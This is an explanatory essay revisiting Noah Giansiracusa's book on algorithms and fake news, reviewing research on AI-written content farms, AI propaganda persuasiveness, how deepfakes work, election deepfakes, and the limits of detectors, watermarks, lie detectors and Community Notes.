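In May 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 49 sites consisting mostly of AI-written articles. By October 2025 it had counted 2,089. In June 2023 it found ads for 141 well-known brands on such sites, and Google had placed more than 90 percent of the ads.

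The economics in chapter 1 help explain this growth. At one dollar per thousand views, a post that costs five dollars to write needs 5,000 views to break even. Giansiracusa put the price of 10,000 words from GPT-3 at about a penny. At that price, a 500-word article costs a twentieth of a cent, and a single view brings in a tenth of a cent. His explanation missed that cheap writing, even if it does little to make one story go viral, makes it possible to profit from thousands of stories that hardly anyone reads.

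It works better for politics. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that false stories were already plentiful and that demand, rather than supply, limited their reach. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, by contrast, told Fortune (2023) that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" in the 2024 election, though he added that he could not prove it. After the election, Simon and Altay concluded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* that other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, had largely overshadowed the influence of AI on the elections of 2023 and 2024. They were checking a view they already held, but an effect as large as the one Etzioni expected would have been hard to miss.

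### Troll farms and persuasion

Giansiracusa also warned in 2022 that troll farms, which pay people to post under false identities, could mass-produce fake news and run large experiments to find out what goes viral. The mass production has happened. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that began using an OpenAI language model in September 2023 to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the site's earlier ones.

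Social media campaigns have adopted the same tools. Schneier (2024) pointed to a Russian bot farm that used AI to impersonate Americans and an Iranian group that generated comments with ChatGPT. OpenAI shut down the Iranian group's accounts and said most of the group's posts had received few or no likes, shares or comments. This fits Giansiracusa's point that going viral is difficult.

There is less evidence for the experiments he imagined, which a troll farm could run without disclosing them. The closest public example is a study by University of Zurich researchers, who secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit debating forum, to measure how often the comments changed people's minds. The forum's moderators revealed the study in 2025.

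When the book appeared, it was uncertain whether such text persuades people. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reported that the share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages by GPT-3. Researchers had selected the messages, and The Next Web (2021) objected that GPT-3 could not produce good misinformation without such selection.

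Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) answered much of that objection in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans. Among participants who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with claims from real foreign propaganda. Agreement rose to 47.4 percent among those who read the original articles and 43.5 percent among those who read GPT-3's versions. With little human help, the model discussed in the book was nearly as persuasive as professional propagandists.

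Conversation gives newer models a further advantage. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, but less accurate ones. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, however, whereas a propagandist must first get people to start a conversation.

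### Patterns and common sense

Giansiracusa's broadest claim about AI was that it only found patterns and lacked common sense. Anyone who took this as a limit on what AI could achieve was wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

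People dispute who deserves credit for the method, but the result is very different from GPT-3's invented story about Andrew Wiles. By November, mathematicians at MIT were discussing what *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes as a challenge to long-established research norms.

Giansiracusa may have been right that AI and human reasoning differ, but the difference turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave people and leading models puzzles that each depended on a simple abstract rule. On the text versions, the best models matched human accuracy, but they explained their answers with rules based on superficial features more often than people did.

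Giansiracusa's practical conclusion, that people must supervise AI, does not depend on AI lacking common sense. The operators of DCWeekly wanted slanted stories, and a more capable model would only have written them better.

### How deepfakes work

Profile photos like Oliver Taylor's typically come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image and gives the probability that it is a real photo. Training uses the score

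V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

where x runs over real photos. The score is high when D tells real images from generated ones, so training adjusts D to raise it and G to lower it. Both networks start out terrible, and each one's progress forces the other to improve.

Face swaps use a different method, the autoencoder. This is a network with an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that reconstructs it. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, and the encoder might reduce them to 50. To put person A's face on a film of person B, programmers train one decoder on pictures of A and another on pictures of B, but give both the same encoder. If one of the 50 numbers records how widely A is smiling, it then does the same for B. (Giansiracusa cautions that the real numbers are seldom so easy to interpret.) The program encodes each frame of B and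 reconstructs it with A's decoder:

new frame = decoder_A(encoder(frame of B))

If B looks to the left with a big smile, A does so in the new frame.

This method needs an existing film. In November 2022 Giansiracusa wrote that generating faces from scratch "applies only to photos, not videos", but this was already becoming outdated. In September Meta had announced Make-A-Video, which turned written descriptions into clips a few seconds long, and Google had followed with Imagen Video in October. In February 2024 OpenAI showed scenes up to a minute long made by its Sora model. A month later Schneier and a co-author listed Sora among the tools that made convincing political fakes easier to produce.

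These programs are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to training videos and train a network to remove it. To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a written description. Sora divides a video into small blocks, each covering part of the picture over a short stretch of time, and removes noise from the blocks together. This helps keep a face or a room consistent throughout the video. The user doesn't need a film to alter or a large collection of pictures of the victim.

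### Pornography and politics

In May 2019 someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to about three-quarters of its normal speed, which made her sound drunk. Drew Harwell of the Washington Post reported that one copy on Facebook had more than two million views. The book calls such edits shallowfakes because they involve no AI.

President Ali Bongo of Gabon went abroad for medical treatment in 2018, and his long absence gave rise to conspiracy theories. The government released a video to prove that he was alive. The video was probably genuine, but opponents called it a deepfake, and about a week later a group of soldiers attempted a coup. The crisis had begun before the video, with rumours and secrecy about his health, and the existence of deepfakes gave his opponents a new argument.

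In April 2018, after the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub spoke out about the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl, someone put her face into a pornographic video. The video spread widely, and strangers posted her phone number online. Later that year, she wrote in HuffPost that she had gone to hospital with heart palpitations and had begun to censor herself. Her case was more typical than Bongo's. For *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Henry Ajder and colleagues at the deepfake-detection company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them non-consensual pornography.

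This warning has held up better than the book's others about deepfakes. Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) discussed how Grok, the chatbot on X, had generated images that undressed real people without their consent. A European Union ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

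### False videos believed, real ones denied

In politics, Giansiracusa worried that people would believe fake videos and also that they would dismiss real ones as fakes. Early elections gave little support to the first worry. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, found that synthetic media had very little impact on the 2020 US election. The notable exception was a fake persona with a GAN-generated face, used in a campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter. In March 2022 a deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, but Giansiracusa noted that the video was low quality and deceived few people, and that Zelensky himself denied it almost immediately.

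The 2024 elections were a harder test because the tools had improved. In the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from WIRED's database of election deepfakes. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they judged that someone could have made similar material cheaply without AI. The database omits fakes that journalists never noticed, and counting cases does not rule out that one of them had a large effect. But the Atlantic Council (2024) also found that few deepfakes had the impact observers had feared, and it quoted Microsoft analysts who saw many propagandists returning to simple edits and false captions.

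The usual counterexample is from Slovakia, where a fake recording circulated days before the September 2023 parliamentary election. In it, an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and the Brennan Center wrote in a 2024 email that the recording may have tipped the result. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that this explanation ignored other causes, including years of pro-Russian propaganda and public distrust of institutions.

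By the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Many of these ads were harmless and used AI pictures in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that researchers had identified 220 videos as at least partly AI-made, and that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it. Kapoor and Narayanan's reassuring count therefore describes an earlier stage of the technology's use. The spending figures don't show whether voters believed the ads.

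The second part of the worry is what the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a hypothetical response from the politician. Calling the story "fake news" or a "deepfake" won back more support than silence or an apology when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when it was a video.

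That result counts against Giansiracusa's fear that deepfakes would destroy trust in video, at least for the period of the experiments. They took place before anyone could generate a realistic scene from a sentence, and people who know how easy this has become may be more willing to believe a politician who calls real footage fake. Politicians have tried this, including Donald Trump, who falsely claimed in August 2024 that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made by AI, although thousands of people attended and other cameras recorded the event.

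### Giansiracusa's later views

In March 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Giansiracusa called for prompt regulation of chatbots in Scientific American's *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, naming mass-produced misinformation among the dangers. In a Twitter thread the same month, Giansiracusa (2023) objected to a newspaper article that compared AI experts' estimates of the chance of doomsday to engineers' estimates of the chance that a plane would crash. He wrote that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI figures were "completely unscientific".

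By 2026 Giansiracusa's forecasts were more about advertising than false news. He told Higher Education Digest that AI's effect on society is very hard to predict, but that it seemed almost inevitable that companies would put ads in chatbot conversations and use what people confide there to target them elsewhere on the web.

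## Can algorithms detect and limit false news?

Giansiracusa also examines programs that try to recognise machine-written text, deepfakes, lies, fake accounts and false claims. He advises readers to treat their output as a lead for a person to follow up. Most of these programs test for something narrower than whether a story is true, and many do so unreliably.

### Machine-written text

One way to detect text from a language model is to use a similar model to calculate how probable each word was, given the words before it. Language models mostly pick words they rate as probable, while people choose improbable words more often. In an invented example, a detector gives the words of one text the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and those of another 0.5, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.05. The average of −ln p, where p is a word's probability, is 0.83 for the first text and 2.03 for the second, so the second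 is more likely to have been written by a person.

In his 2022 *Notices* article, Giansiracusa wrote that detecting machine-written text by how predictable its words are works reasonably well when the scoring model closely resembles the one that wrote the text. Otherwise the detector rates many of the words as improbable and labels the text human-written. He judged the method "not too practical" because new variants of GPT-3 were appearing all the time. The method also mislabels human writing as machine-written. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, whose plainer vocabulary is easier to predict. On average, the detectors labeled more than half of the essays machine-written.

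Newer detectors learn from large collections of human-written and machine-generated text. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on medium and long passages. Mike Perkins, a professor who has found text detectors unreliable, expects an "arms race" in which detectors struggle to keep up, according to The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026).

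Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would do little against false news. It would flag an accurate article that a reporter had translated with ChatGPT, but it would not flag the Denver Guardian's invented story about an FBI agent, because a person wrote it.

### Deepfake detectors

Deepfake detectors are neural networks that learn from examples of real and fake media. Some examine single frames for traces that editing or generation leaves in the pixels, and others compare successive frames for unnatural movement. Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

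Many deepfake detectors have an AUC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, close to the maximum of 1 on academic test sets. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material people had encountered in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 1,975 images. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, who suspected it was fake. The AUC of freely available detectors fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The best commercial detectors correctly classified about 78 percent of videos, 82 percent of images and 89 percent of audio recordings. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. They estimated that trained people could reach at least 90 percent accuracy, based on how often their own analysts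 agreed.

Detectors that expect a single fake face did badly on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and background music hid many fake voices. The larger problem was old training data. When the researchers retrained the free detectors on part of the new collection, most improved considerably. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81 percent on the images by tuning a simple method more carefully, almost matching the best commercial tool.

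Video generators have advanced since then. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and made 2,420 fake ones with seven recent generators. Nine detectors had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70. People recognised 76 percent of the real clips but only 52.6 percent of the fakes. The test was hard because the clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, so nobody could check whether the voice matched the lips. All nine detectors had also been trained on FaceForensics++, an older collection of manipulated faces. The results are therefore stronger evidence that detectors become outdated than that a good detector is impossible.

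The detection company BitMind tries to solve this by paying outsiders to compete at making and catching fakes, then retraining its detector on the results. Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the product in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* and report that newer versions did better on generators the oldest version had not been trained on. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the detector had an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the best earlier commercial result. But when they set it to raise false alarms on 1 percent of real videos, it caught only 24 percent of the fakes.

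That is a serious weakness for a social media platform, where most videos are genuine. If a platform scanned a million videos, of which 10,000 were fake, a detector with those rates would catch 2,400 fakes and wrongly flag 9,900 real videos, so about four out of five warnings would be false.

A detector's false alarm can itself become disinformation. During the war with Iran in 2026, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours of his death. A detector made by the company Hive gave a 96.9 percent probability that the video was AI-generated, and social media users presented the score as proof that he was dead. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) suggest that a slightly blurred background caused the error. For NewsGuard, they also ran 15 genuine war photos through five detectors,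 which called the photos fake in 10 of the 75 tests. Hive made no mistakes on these, but another tool got six of the 15 wrong. The sample is small, but the Netanyahu case shows how a detector's precise-looking score can add to the liar's dividend by helping people dismiss genuine footage as fake.

The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans with detectors and found that most also missed AI edits to real photos, although they did better on fake audio and unaltered photos.

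People without specialist software can use chatbots to check for fakes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. ChatGPT with GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos, while the best academic detectors scored about 0.75 and 0.74. Some of that lead may come from web searches, since journalists had already written about many of these fakes. Chatbots have done much worse on new material. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on videos from OpenAI's Sora without the visible watermark, and they failed to identify 78 to 95 percent as AI-generated, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). NewsGuard reported that they usually succeeded when the watermark was present.

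### Watermarks and labels

The company that makes a generator can also watermark its output in advance, so that software can identify it later. Google's SynthID marks images, audio and video with a pattern that people cannot perceive but Google's software can find. Another method attaches a signed record of a file's origin, in a format called C2PA. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that OpenAI has adopted SynthID and that Meta and TikTok have released public detectors for content made with their own tools.

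A watermark is strong evidence that a program made or altered a picture, but the lack of one proves very little, because the picture may come from a generator that adds no watermark, or someone may have removed it. EBU Spotlight's journalists defeated SynthID by photographing a screen that showed a marked image, and Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. The evidence in a C2PA record is also lost when someone uploads the file without it.

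Platforms often ignore the marks that survive. In late 2025 the publication Indicator put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about a third of them. In Indicator's second audit, in 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These companies had promised to label such material, so lack of effort is as much to blame as the limits of the technology.

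Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The rules should make ordinary AI content easier to recognise, but a propagandist can use a free model at home and ignore them.

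### Lie detectors

In Chapter 5, Giansiracusa asks whether a program could watch a politician's speech and tell whether the speaker is lying. He argues that such programs would create nearly as much fake news as they prevented, and he calls the claims companies make for them fake news too.

The traditional polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and how well the skin conducts electricity. Lying can change all of these, but so can fear, anger or an embarrassing question, and no bodily reaction occurs only when someone lies. Using a camera and deep learning changes what is measured but doesn't solve this problem. Even a perfect lie detector would miss much false news, because people often share false claims they believe, such as stories about miracle cures.

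EyeDetect is a commercial product that infers lies from eye movements. According to the book, in the company's first field test it worked on well-educated applicants for airline jobs but failed on less educated applicants for security jobs. A system that wrongly flags less educated people as dishonest would turn away honest applicants who already have fewer job options.

The book's other case is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system that looked for tiny facial movements as travellers answered questions. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the system classified four answers as lies. One person's result can't establish an error rate, but if the system typically misjudged one honest answer in four, and the errors were independent, an honest traveller would have only a 1 percent chance (0.75 to the power of 16) of answering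 all 16 questions without being flagged as lying. The EU's AI Act classes such tools as high-risk when police or border authorities use them, but does not ban them.

### Fake accounts and QAnon

Detection works better when platforms can examine behaviour over time. In September 2020 Facebook and Twitter exposed a group of accounts that posed as Americans but belonged to a Russian government operation against Joe Biden. The accounts had synthetic profile photos, but Giansiracusa notes that the companies found them through the accounts' pattern of friends, followers and actions.

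Facebook's program for finding fake accounts used more than 20,000 measurements, many of them about an account's friends, such as the spread of their ages. Facebook trained it first on a large set of accounts labelled by software, then on a smaller set labelled by people. Facebook used it to remove more than five billion accounts in 2020, but still estimated that about 5 percent of its active users were fake. It has to keep removing accounts because new ones cost almost nothing to create.

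Researchers have also tried to recognise false stories by how they spread rather than by their content. The 2018 Twitter study encouraged this idea, since the most popular false stories reached about 20 layers of retweets while true ones seldom went beyond 10. Giansiracusa called the attempt "largely quixotic" because spreading patterns vary between platforms, regions and topics, and false alarms are unavoidable. He thought the patterns could still help decide which suspicious posts human moderators should check first.

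A platform can recognise a harmful movement and still fail to contain it. QAnon was a conspiracy theory that portrayed Donald Trump as fighting a secret ring of child abusers. In August 2020 Facebook removed some QAnon groups but relied mainly on recommending the rest less often. According to Giansiracusa, groups changed their names and wording to avoid the restrictions, and some kept growing. In October Facebook banned all QAnon groups and pages. Recommending groups less often has little effect on people who have already joined. Similarly, switching off X's ranking algorithm did not make users unfollow accounts they had started following while it was on.

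American law leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects a service that removes posts in good faith, so a platform is seldom liable for leaving a falsehood up or taking it down.

### The missing denominator

Facebook officials repeatedly told Congress and the public that the company had a success rate of around 94 percent against hate speech. After the book came out, Giansiracusa pointed out that this was the share of removed hate speech that Facebook's algorithms had found before any user reported it. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen released, Facebook removed only 3 to 5 percent of all hate speech on its platform.

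Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts. Facebook removes 40, and its algorithms found about 38 of those. The success rate is roughly 94 percent, although 960 posts are still up. If users stopped reporting posts, the rate would rise to 100 percent even though the platform would be no cleaner.

Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, replied that removal was the wrong measure. Facebook deletes a post automatically only when it is very confident that the post is hate speech, because a lower threshold would also remove posts by people describing or condemning abuse. It shows other suspicious posts to fewer people. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put hate speech at five of every 10,000 views, down by almost half from nine months earlier. He conceded that the share found by algorithm, by then over 97 percent, "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

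If Facebook halves the views of the 960 remaining posts, people see about half as much hate speech, and Giansiracusa accepted in 2022 that the company had done this effectively. But five in 10,000 is an average over all users. At that rate, someone who views 200 posts a day would see one hateful post every ten days, while members of targeted groups may see many more.

### Fact-checking by software and by crowds

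The tools in chapter 9 do different parts of a fact-checker's job. Full Fact, a British charity, uses language models to pick out claims worth checking from speeches and articles, and leaves the verdict to its staff. SciFact searches medical papers for evidence for or against a claim. Its developers, David Wadden and colleagues (2020), tried it on 36 claims about COVID-19, and an expert found its results plausible for 23. FakerFact judged articles by their style and gave unreliable results on the examples in the book. Style can mislead because writers of false stories can easily imitate a sober tone, and some true stories are sensational.

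Chatbots can now attempt to fact-check news on their own, but an accurate verdict does not always help the reader. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's assessments of news headlines. ChatGPT identified 90 percent of the false headlines, yet readers became no better overall at telling true from false. This was partly because it labeled some true headlines false, and readers then believed those less. Fact-checks by people did help. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models that search the web should make fewer such mistakes.

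Conversations with a language model have produced better results. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with about 2,200 Americans about a conspiracy theory each believed, using evidence to try to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged more than 99 percent of a sample of the model's claims to be true. The same persuasive ability that makes language models useful to propagandists can therefore also correct false beliefs, at least among people willing to talk to them.

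Platforms have moved away from professional fact-checkers. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. Facebook had attached the partners' verdicts to false posts and shown those posts to fewer people. Meta replaced the fact-checkers with notes written by users, modeled on Community Notes on X.

X does not simply count votes on a note. Its algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

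rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

where μ is the average level of ratings, i_u is the user's general generosity, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings, and which often resembles left and right. What remains is i_n, the note's appeal across that divide. X generally shows a note once i_n reaches 0.40.

In an invented example, μ is 0.3, both users have an i_u of 0, and their positions are +0.5 and −0.5. A partisan note with i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 1 has predicted ratings of 1 from the first user and 0 from the second. A neutral note with i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0 has a predicted rating of 0.9 from both. Only the neutral note appears, and recruiting more supporters from one side would not help the partisan note much.

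Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cuts later reposts of a misleading post by 46 percent, but cuts reposts over the post's whole life by only 12 percent, because most of the sharing happens before the note appears. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that has been in a legal fight with X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election that had accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes to all users on 74 percent of the posts. Requiring agreement between opposing sides protects against bias but works poorly on the most divisive falsehoods, because people disagree about the correction too.

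In July 2025 X began a trial that let AI programs write notes, which appear only if human raters with different views find them helpful. This could get notes written sooner, but the raters still need time to agree, and a large number of AI-written notes would give them more to read.
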